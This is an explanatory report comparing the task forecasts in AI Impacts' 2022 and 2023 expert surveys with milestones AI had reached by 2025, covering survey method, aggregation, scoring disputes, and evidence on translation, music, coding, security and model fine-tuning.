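# How the Task Forecasts in AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 Expert Surveys Compare with What AI Has Achieved

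## What did the 2022 and 2023 surveys ask, and how can the answers be scored?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks people who publish AI research what they expect from AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every round. The first was in 2016, and the next two followed in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, from October 2025, Grace mentions a 2024 round whose results were still to come. The most quoted questions are about the long run, including when machines will outdo people at everything. But each round also asks respondents when they think AI could reach much smaller milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a history essay for school, or winning at poker. Many of their dates fell in the 2020s, so a good part of the list can already be compared with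 what AI systems have done.

### The respondents

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 surveys together in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In 2022 they wrote to about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). For 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and offered each respondent $50. That year 2,778 people replied, 15% of the 18,459 whose addresses worked.

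The bigger and broader pool of respondents in 2023 does not seem to have moved the forecasts by itself. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 answers of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those of people who had not. For 30 of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the two groups' dates for a 50% chance were within 0.6 years of each other. The exceptions were beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years apart) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

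Critics more often complain about the response rate. One reader, commenting on AI Impacts' summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that 15% leaves too much room for bias and pointed out that some leading medical journals reject surveys with response rates below 60%. Grace and colleagues reply that large invitation lists usually get low response rates, that about 10% is normal for lists of more than 20,000, and that their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also looked up a sample of non-respondents and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This could affect the task forecasts, since people in industry presumably see the newest systems first, but the size of any effect on the dates is unclear.

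### The question

Each respondent in 2023 got four tasks, picked at random, so each task drew about 250 estimates. The 2022 list had 32 tasks, all of them from the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts kept them in whether or not machines could arguably do them already. The 2023 list had the same 32 and seven new ones:

- solving a long-unsolved problem in mathematics
- installing the wiring in a house
- fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further so that it does better on some measure
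- finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software
- replicating a published machine-learning study
- carrying out a new study and writing the paper
- building a website that takes payments

AI Impacts asked when each task would be "feasible" for AI, not when AI would be doing it in ordinary use. It counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to build one.

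Each task has a short name, which appears in the charts, and a longer description, which the respondents read. "Fold laundry" means folding it as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, so a robot that folds neatly but slowly would not qualify. The Python task is to write concise, efficient and readable code for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a specification of what a sorted list is and a few examples of lists being sorted this way. The pop-music task is to produce, as a finished audio file, a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", whether or not it actually charts.

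Half the respondents were asked in how many years the chance of a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The fixed-years framing has produced later dates in all three rounds, although someone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers under both. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example from a question about the job of retail salesperson. Among respondents asked about 2043, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do the job by then. Among those asked for the year of a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the two framings equal weight in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the journal article, because they do not know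 which is more accurate.

### From answers to a single date

Either framing produces three pairs of a year and a probability for each respondent. AI Impacts combines several hundred of these sets into one date as follows.

1. For each respondent, fit a gamma curve to the three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and the fit picks the pair that makes the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible.
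2. For each future date t, average the heights of all the curves: F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
3. Find the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. That is the aggregate 50% year.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose three people forecast a task under the fixed-probabilities framing. Ann gives a 10% chance within half a year, 50% within 3 years and 90% within 10. Ben's years are 0.8, 5 and 17, and Cy's are 4.6, 30 and 100. A gamma curve fits each of these almost exactly, and around the point that matters the curves have these heights:

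| Years after the survey | Ann | Ben | Cy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 6 | 75% | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| 7 | 80% | 62% | 15% | 52% |

The average curve crosses 50% after about 6.4 years. The median answer, meaning the 50% year of the middle respondent, is Ben's 5 years. The average is later because Cy's distant answer lowers the curve, while the median doesn't depend on how distant that answer is. If Cy had said 300 years instead of 30 (and stretched the other two answers to match), the median would still be 5 years and the average curve would cross 50% after about 7.6. Averaging curves is still much less affected by extreme answers than averaging years, which would give 103 years in this case. It also works when people answer "never". In the 2023 analysis, Grace and colleagues entered those answers as 100 million years, and they report that the exact figure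 made no difference.

The weakest step is probably the curve fitting. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points, and Adamczewski found that some of the fits were poor, with the worst miss always at the 10% or 90% point. But when he used more flexible curves that match all three points, the aggregate hardly changed. The choice between mean and median had a large effect. He tested whole occupations and human-level AI, where answers are more scattered than for most of the small tasks, so the gap between mean and median may well be smaller for a typical milestone.

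### A disagreement over simple Python code

This distinction probably explains why two writers give different dates for the 2022 survey's forecast of when AI would write simple Python code. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, lists it as 2025. Benjamin Todd, in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, puts it at around 2027 and says the 2023 respondents brought it forward to 2025.

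Alexander says he uses the median prediction, and his list looks consistent with that. Of his 32 dates for 2022, sixteen are 2027, exactly five years after the survey, and six are 2032, exactly ten years after. People tend to give round numbers, so the median answer is often round, whereas an average of many curves would be unlikely to produce round numbers this often. Todd also calls his dates medians, but he takes them from the chart by Grace and colleagues, which plots aggregate 50% years. Those aggregates include the fixed-years answers, which run later, and are influenced by people like Cy. One would expect these differences to produce a gap of about two years. So both writers may well be right about 2022, because they report different statistics. But comparing Alexander's 2025 with Todd's 2025 would wrongly suggest that nothing changed between the surveys. Grace and colleagues' ranking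 shows that simple Python code is among the tasks whose aggregate dates fell most from 2022 to 2023.

### What the respondents forecast

In 2023 the aggregate 50% year was within ten years, so by about 2033, for all but six of the 39 tasks. The preprint has "all but four" in one sentence and then lists six. The journal version corrects the count. The preprint's waiting times for the six, with calendar years counted from 2023, are these:

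| Task | Years from 2023 | Aggregate 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world by spending time in it | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
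| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

Simple Python code had the earliest date, followed by the history essay, the video game Angry Birds, and looking up simple facts on the web. Respondents gave even odds by 2028 for the payment website, for fine-tuning a language model, and for a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist. Tasks expected later, but still within ten years, included the Putnam competition (a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates), a five-kilometre race against the fastest human runners, learning Go from no more games than a human champion plays, and the security flaw.

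ChatGPT was released in November 2022, between the two surveys. From the first survey to the second, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of 1.0 year earlier. Because the second survey took place a year after the first, the average wait from survey to forecast date shrank by about two years. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, moved much further, from 2060 to 2047.

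The shifts for individual tasks are less certain than the average shift. Grace and colleagues tested each one using only the fixed-probabilities answers, and seven of the 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. The largest was for writing a best-selling novel or story, where the typical answer fell by about six years. For simple Python code, the estimated fall was 2.5 years, but the margin of error includes no change.

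### A rule for scoring

To compare these dates with events, one has to decide what counts as success. The rule for every milestone here is that a system must satisfy the full description that respondents read, and the short name is not enough. The date is that of the first public demonstration that does so. The margin is the forecast year minus that year, so a positive margin means that AI got there before the forecast date. Each milestone then gets one of four verdicts:

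- **Met by the end of 2025:** someone had publicly shown a system that satisfies the full wording by then.
- **Met in 2026:** the first such demonstration came after that.
- **Disputed:** a system satisfies the wording on one reasonable reading and fails it on another, or the evidence is too thin to tell.
- **Not shown:** there is no public demonstration that fits.

The rule is lopsided because respondents forecast when a task would be feasible, and a demonstration can only come after that, sometimes long after. If a lab takes ten months to build a laundry robot, the task could, by the survey's definition, have been feasible ten months earlier. If no lab wants to enter a robot in a road race or train a program on Angry Birds, those tasks may be feasible for years without being demonstrated. A demonstration before the forecast date is therefore good evidence that AI arrived early, but the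 lack of one does not prove that a forecast was too early. A commenter on AI Impacts' forum post made the same complaint, that events can show these predictions to be too long but never too short. That is a little too strong, because failure is some evidence that a forecast was too early when labs have plainly tried hard at the task.

Timing also biases the score in this direction. By the end of 2025, a milestone forecast for 2030 can have been met early or still be open, but it can't yet be late. A count of the milestones met so far will therefore make the respondents look too cautious, even if their dates are good on the whole. A 50% year is the year by which a milestone is as likely as not to have been met, so if the forecasts are well judged, about half of the milestones should arrive earlier. One early arrival doesn't make a forecast bad, but a large share of milestones arriving well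 ahead of their dates would count against the respondents. Small margins are weak evidence, because using the median answer instead of the aggregate year can apparently move a forecast by two years.

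## Which milestones were met before the 2022 survey or within months of it?

An early assessment suggested that the respondents' task forecasts were fairly accurate. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, compared answers from the 2016 survey, which had the same 32 tasks, with what AI labs had publicly shown by February 2023. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

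To score the individual forecasts he used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given to each event and what happened:

B = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore took the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey, which left labs a further year to show a result, in line with the survey's definition of "feasible". Respondents had named years only for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, so he gave each task the highest of those that the median answer had reached, or 10% if it had reached none. His forecasts and verdicts work out like this:

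| Probability used | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives Levermore's score of 0.21. If the respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored about 0.27, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. So the dates were about right on the whole. It is less clear that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, at random, and got a worse score of 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles of his table is 0.27. Anyone who had given every task the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though they could only have known to pick 31% in hindsight.

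One reader scoring the same list replied that the 2022 answers undid this good result. The 2022 respondents predicted that AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT did a few months later, and at least one that AI had clearly done already. The reader argued that the earlier success was probably luck, unless the 2022 respondents were a worse group than the 2016 ones. There is no obvious sign that they were, since AI Impacts used the same definition of an expert both times and got similar response rates.

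The 2016 result also depended on when Levermore checked. Alexander credits ChatGPT with five of the ten tasks Levermore counted as met. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, a scorer would have found five tasks met against almost nine expected and called the same forecasts too optimistic.

### The nine early milestones

Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 answers in 2023, with three judges. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median 2016 answer and six that came later. For 2022, he counted nine that came earlier. The dates and forecasts below are his, but the verdicts in the last column are not, since they depend on the full wording of each task.

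| Milestone | First met | 2016 median | 2022 median | Margin in 2022 (years) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 | 8 | Met |
| Group images of new kinds of object into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 | 4 | Met |
| Write Python code for algorithms like quicksort | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 | 4 | Disputed |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 | 5 | Disputed |
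| Answer searchable factoid questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 | 4.5 | Met |
| Answer searchable open-ended questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 | 5 | Met |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 | 10 | Met |
| Write a good history essay for school | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | Met |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 | 9 | Disputed |

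AI had done the first three tasks in the table before the survey opened in June 2022. Poker is the clearest case. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat human players at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series champion, and all three judges accepted this. Alexander credits five more milestones to ChatGPT, which came out just under four months after the survey closed. He doesn't name them, but he says respondents had expected them to take 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years, and those figures fit the five rows dated 2022.

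Alexander grades two other tasks inconsistently. When grading the 2016 answers, he dates human-level speech transcription to 2022 and making a video of a scene from a new angle to 2021, but when grading the 2022 answers, he leaves both open. Levermore counted both as met. Including them would bring the number of early milestones to eleven, and the extra two would have margins of five and six years.

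The verdict on the Python milestone depends on what "given" means in the requirement that the system be given only a specification and a few examples. One member of AI Impacts held that language models don't qualify, because their training data is full of quicksort programs. The opposing argument is that "given" describes what the system receives when it does the task. The StarCraft milestone has a similar phrase, "given a video of the screen", which seems to limit what a program sees while it plays, not what it trains on. The second reading is more natural, but the first is reasonable enough for the verdict to be disputed.

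Whether AI had met the milestone for sorting long lists is more doubtful. Alexander's judges counted it as met because of ChatGPT, while another scorer cited a specialised algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers faster than standard routines. Since they relied on such different systems, they probably don't agree on what the milestone requires. The evidence for explaining moves is thin, because the task covers any computer game that a machine plays well, and one scorer accepted it largely on the basis of a single game of Scrabble in which ChatGPT explained its own moves.

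The judgments on the two kinds of searchable question are safer, though 2022 may be a little early. The survey meant questions whose answers can be found on the web, and ChatGPT could not search the web at its release. Chatbots that could followed in early 2023, so a strict scorer might reduce both margins by a year.

The history essay had to get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore marked this milestone as not met in February 2023, but readers questioned that judgment when his post appeared on the discussion site LessWrong as *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. One reader had ChatGPT write an essay about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high mark. Levermore later said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, probably met the standard, so Alexander's date of 2023 looks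 right.

### Nine early, none late

Alexander counts nine milestones in the 2022 survey as met earlier than expected, and none on time or late. But none could have been late yet, because the earliest median answer in that survey was 2024.

A better test is whether the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. For each of the 32 tasks, respondents named a year by which it had a 10% chance of being feasible. If they were well calibrated, about three tasks should have become feasible before their named years. Alexander reports that eight did. (He describes these as falling outside a 90% confidence interval. The range between the 10% and 90% dates covers only 80%, but he is right that respondents gave each of the eight less than a 10% chance of becoming feasible so early.) If the tasks were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would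 produce eight or more such cases about 1.2% of the time.

The count of eight makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Three of the eight are tasks that AI had done before the survey. The respondents' answers for those were wrong, but the mistake was about the present and is little evidence of how well they could predict. Without those three, five of 29 tasks beat their 10% dates. One would expect about three, and chance alone would produce five or more about 16% of the time. The tasks are also not independent. All five arrived with a single product, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. If one doesn't count sorting and explaining moves as met, because their verdicts are disputed, three of 29 remain, as good calibration predicts.

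On the other hand, Alexander was counting within about a year of the survey. Most of the 10% dates were probably still ahead, so well-calibrated respondents should have seen fewer than three early arrivals by then, and more could follow. The averaged curves that Grace and colleagues use would probably do somewhat better than Alexander's medians, because a minority who think a task is nearly done can raise the average to 10% quite soon. The test counts against the 2022 respondents, but much less heavily than "eight of nine" would if taken at face value.

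### Why the 2022 dates were so late

The five-year forecast for winning at poker is still odd, because the respondents publish AI research. They may have assumed that a question about a task AI had already done meant something harder. Alexander checks this explanation against the five ChatGPT tasks, which no public system had done at the time of the survey. Respondents expected those to take years too, so the explanation can't fully account for their forecasts. Their forecasts averaged 6.6 years for the ChatGPT tasks and 3.7 years for the three that AI had already done, so they did seem to regard the latter as nearer.

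However, the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within four months. By Alexander's verdicts, those five tasks were therefore already feasible at the time of the survey, and the right answer was zero years rather than the three months he gives, though few people outside OpenAI could have known that.

Another possibility is that many respondents did not know the state of the art. Alexander says many of them work on narrow problems, such as a new computer vision program, and may never have thought about questions like these. The 2023 answers don't settle the matter. ChatGPT was well known by then, and the aggregate date for simple Python code was still 2025, but the method handles finished tasks badly because someone answering in the fixed-years framing has no way to say "already". An aggregate date two years in the future is therefore weak evidence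 that most respondents thought AI couldn't yet do the task.

Alexander suggests a third explanation, that people give the same number of years regardless of when someone asks. He takes this from Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. For smaller tasks the number might be five or ten years. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast moved three years later, halfway between no change, which would be expected if respondents had stable views about dates, and the six years expected if they always gave the same number. Grace and colleagues also find that forecasts moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compare with the 2016 results, and earlier for three.

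Alexander's figures contain a worse sign. For the nine milestones in the table above, the median slip from 2016 to 2022 was five years. For the other 23 tasks it was two. So forecasts receded most for the tasks that AI had just done or was about to do. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected tasks to fall and the order in which they fell. (The task they expected first, beating the best players of Angry Birds, was still open when he wrote.)

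Respondents don't always place milestones a fixed number of years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2060, whereas a fixed distance would have moved it to 2067. Most task dates also moved earlier after ChatGPT. But this explanation fits the numbers best, and it is compatible with respondents not knowing the state of the art. Someone who doesn't follow poker programs and thinks about the question for a minute may well say "five years", whether in 2016 or 2022.

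A different survey suggests that people can forecast AI progress well when they know what AI can already do. AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, about a year ahead, of the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
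|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters expected big gains and were close on most of them, but they made one overestimate and clearly missed on Cybench. News helped some of them, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was still open. They did worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against their median forecast of $16 billion. The starting figure they saw for that question was out of date, though Epoch AI thinks this explains only part of the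 error.

These people weren't necessarily better forecasters than the published researchers, because they had to look only one year ahead, they saw the current score, and nobody could argue about whether an AI had reached 40%. They were also an unusual group. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The comparison can't separate the effect of clearer questions from that of respondents who were keener on AI, but it makes it harder to argue that AI progress is unpredictable even a year ahead.

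### What Grace and others have said about the forecasts

Grace has not claimed that the task dates are accurate. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues see signs that the respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask", and they know of no unusual forecasting skill in the group. They doubt the forecasts because respondents disagreed widely and small changes in wording changed the answers a lot. But they note that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess. They recommend using the forecasts along with other evidence, such as trends in computer hardware and the views of professional forecasters.

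None of this compares the forecasts with events. The October 2025 journal version gives the same two reasons, although Levermore's scoring had been on AI Impacts' website since March 2023. Grace's AI Impacts post about the 2023 results does not discuss which milestones AI had already reached, and Grace appears to have published no scoring of them.

One reader on LessWrong was surprised that the 2016 forecasts did so well in Levermore's scoring. Others had doubts about the 2022 respondents from the start. When Grace announced the 2022 results that August, a reader thought that most researchers had not taken in the previous five years of progress. A member of the survey team, speaking personally, replied that such surveys are not much use for working out when things will happen if you already follow the subject closely, but that they are useful for learning what researchers believe, which matters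 for other reasons.

In *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, a review for 80,000 Hours, Todd (2025) judges that the researchers' estimates have historically been "too pessimistic", and he is sceptical of their specific numbers. He argues that a person can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm without being good at thinking about trends across the field. His example is simple Python code, which he thinks AI could write perhaps in 2023 and definitely by 2024. That is two or three years later than the date Alexander's judges gave. By Todd's dates, the 2022 forecast of 2027 was three or four years too late, but the 2023 forecast of 2025 was only one or two years too late.

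## Which language, music, software and research milestones were met by the end of 2025?

Of the fourteen milestones about language, music, software or research, AI had met five by the end of 2025, each before its forecast date. Four are disputed, and nobody has shown a system that meets any of the remaining five.

In the table below, the 2022 dates are the median answers that Alexander lists, and the 2023 dates are aggregate 50% years from Grace and colleagues. Many of the 2023 dates appear only as points on a chart, but the chart orders tasks from earliest to latest, so a task's neighbours set limits on its date. For example, fine-tuning and every task listed before it fall in 2028 or earlier. Margins use the 2022 date where there is one. Where a later test confirmed what an existing system could do, the date given is the system's release date.

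| Milestone | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | First shown | Verdict | Margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2027 | by 2028 | 2023 | Met | 4 |
| Translate a new language using one bilingual document | 2032 | 2030–2033 | – | Not shown | – |
| Translate speech in a new language using subtitled films | 2028 | by 2028 | – | Not shown | – |
| Transcribe varied accents in noise | 2027 | by 2028 | 2023 | Met | 4 |
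| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2027 | by 2028 | 2025 | Disputed | 2 if met |
| Provide telephone banking | 2027 | by 2028 | – | Not shown | – |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2029 | by 2030 | 2025 | Disputed | 4 if met |
| Produce a song in a named artist's style | 2027 | by 2028 | – | Not shown | – |
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 2032 | about 2030 | – | Not shown | – |
| Build a payment website | not asked | by 2028 | 2025 | Met | up to 3 |
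| Fine-tune a language model | not asked | by 2028 | 2025 | Met | up to 3 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | not asked | 2030–2033 | 2025 | Met | 5 to 8 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | not asked | 2035 | 2025 | Disputed | 10 if met |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | not asked | 2042 | 2025 | Disputed | 17 if met |

The five tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 all rule out further human input once the system has its instructions. The nine older tasks do not state this restriction, so a loose reading would let a person help a little with the song task. The research paper task is one of the five added in 2023 and does not allow such help.

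### Translation and speech

The ordinary translation milestone requires a system to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Yan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with professional translators of different experience levels. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior professionals and more than the senior ones. Junior professionals should be better than untrained bilinguals, so GPT-4 probably exceeded this standard. The study covered only a few language pairs, so there is a little doubt about whether GPT-4 met the standard for most popular languages in 2023.

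Translating a newly discovered language is much harder, because the system gets only one document in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone. The nearest test uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any text on the web. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and one of the researchers learned from the same materials for comparison. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to that person when translating into Kalamang but was clearly worse when translating into English, the direction the milestone requires. The models also had a grammar book to explain how the language works, which a Rosetta Stone does not provide, and the milestone requires the system to match a team of experts.

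No comparable test seems to exist for learning a language from subtitled films. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper learned partly from audio paired with English translations, so the general approach works. But a fair test would exclude one language from the training data and then teach it to the system only through subtitled films. Few labs have a reason to try this, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

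Patman and Chodroff (2024) directly compared how well British listeners and several speech recognisers transcribed speech in background noise. The large version of Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it was about level with them. That version dates from November 2023, a year after the date Alexander gives in one of his tables. The experiment tested noise but not accents, so it covers only part of the milestone, though a "typical human" also struggles with unfamiliar accents.

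The voice milestone specifies an expert listener and a voice actor. Lavan and colleagues (2025) instead asked ordinary listeners to judge whether short recordings came from a human or a computer. The listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices to be human, against 62% of the real ones, which is close to indistinguishable. But an expert might notice flat acting over a whole page that nobody would notice in a sentence.

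The telephone banking milestone is harder than it looks, because the system must handle one-off requests as well as a human operator without annoying customers more. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the cuts within weeks and apologised, while the staff union said that calls were increasing. This shows that a bank can put a bot on its phone lines without meeting the milestone, though the best-resourced lab might still have been able to build a system that met it.

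### Songs and fiction

In November 2025, songs by two AI-generated acts appeared on Billboard charts other than the Top 40. "Walk My Walk", a country song by Breaking Rust, reached number one on the Country Digital Song Sales chart, which counts paid downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart. A song by Xania Monet, whose lyrics are by the poet Telisha Jones, entered a radio chart for adult R&B.

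The milestone requires a song good enough for the Top 40 but doesn't require it to chart, which makes the milestone easier to meet and harder to judge. Many songs that are good enough never chart, because success also depends on fame, marketing and luck. Neither the lack of an AI song in the Top 40 nor a number one on a small chart would therefore settle the question. Better evidence came from Sweden in January 2026, when a largely AI-generated song credited to "Jacub" topped Spotify's national list. The Swedish music industry kept it off the official chart because of how it was made. Its producers say that people shaped the song throughout, so a strict scorer could object that the system did not compose it.

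A 2025 listening test also suggests that AI songs pass as ordinary commercial music. The polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, and 97% failed to tell which were fully AI-generated. The test is much weaker evidence for the milestone about a named artist, which requires that experienced listeners be unable to tell the song from a new one by, for example, Taylor Swift. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), an experiment with songs that people had made using the music generator Suno, found that listeners got better at spotting the AI song when the two songs in a pair were similar. A listener comparing an imitation with the artist's own work has this advantage. The best-known imitation, the 2023 song "Heart on My Sleeve", used AI to copy the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, but a person wrote and performed it.

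The forecast for writing best-selling fiction changed the most. AI Impacts says the expected wait fell by more than half between the surveys, bringing the expected date to around 2030. If the wait was seven years in 2023, it must have been more than fourteen in 2022. That puts the 2022 aggregate date at about 2036 or later, although the median answer that year was 2032.

The new date looks plausible for short passages. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, and had AI do the same. Other trained writers judged the excerpts and strongly preferred the human versions when the AI worked from a prompt alone. When the researchers fine-tuned models on individual authors' complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, the judges preferred the AI versions, strongly for style and more modestly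 for quality. But a novel is about 200 times as long as these excerpts and needs a coherent plot. The milestone also accepts a short story, which might be a much easier target, but short stories don't often make the best-seller list on their own, so it is hard to say what "good enough" would mean for one.

### Payment websites and security flaws

By 2025, website builders such as Lovable and Replit, and coding agents such as Claude Code, could turn a written specification into a working online shop connected to a payment company such as Stripe. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. No single demonstration stands out, and the milestone could arguably be dated to 2024.

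The main doubt is about security. In *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications, and could break into about half of the programs that otherwise worked. In May 2025, researchers found that 170 of 1,645 sites built with Lovable exposed their users' data. But the milestone requires "secure payment integration", and a site that sends customers to Stripe's own checkout page never handles their card numbers. A few secure sites are enough to meet the milestone, even if many others are unsafe.

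Respondents were most clearly too cautious about the security-flaw milestone, which they placed last among the tasks they expected within ten years. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software with no human help. Together the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

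The 11 patches matter most for the verdict, because a planted flaw exists only in the organisers' copy of a project. The survey describes a system that works from a one-sentence instruction. These systems were specialised, but they needed no instruction at all, so they hardly fall short on that point. The security company AISLE later used its AI system to find all twelve flaws fixed in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic and is among the most closely examined code in the world.

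### Fine-tuning a language model

To meet this milestone, an AI must download an open language model and fine-tune it without help so that it scores higher on a benchmark chosen in advance. The result does not have to match what human engineers achieve.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Rank and colleagues, tests almost exactly this. An agent gets a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and has ten hours on one high-end graphics processor to train it for a given benchmark. The agent finds or makes its own training data and chooses the method. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the scoring program or substitute another model. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had tuned to follow instructions.

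This counts as a success under the survey's wording, because the base models score far lower before tuning. It would fail a stricter test, such as matching the developers' own tuned versions, though even that depends on the benchmark. One of the agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, brought Google's small Gemma 3 model to 89% on a test of calling software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. Codex Max came out in November 2025, so the milestone was met just before the end of the year, though agents could probably manage a small improvement on an easy benchmark well before that.

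The instructions exceed the survey's one-sentence limit. The condensed version in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), which follows the wording of *PostTrainBench*, states the goal in one sentence, then lists the benchmarks, the scoring program and where to save the model. None of this tells the agent how to train, so it seems fair to count it as a description of the task.

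Agents have come closer to the developers since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports these scores for one base model, Qwen3-4B, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent:

| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned by the agent | Tuned by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
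| Open-ended chat (ArenaHard) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

The agent closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version, calculated as (36.5 − 4.5) / (44.8 − 4.5). Its version was better than the developer's at calling software tools, somewhat worse at school mathematics and short programs, and bad at open-ended chat. These figures are for one base model, so they can't be compared directly with the 23.2%, which is an average across several.

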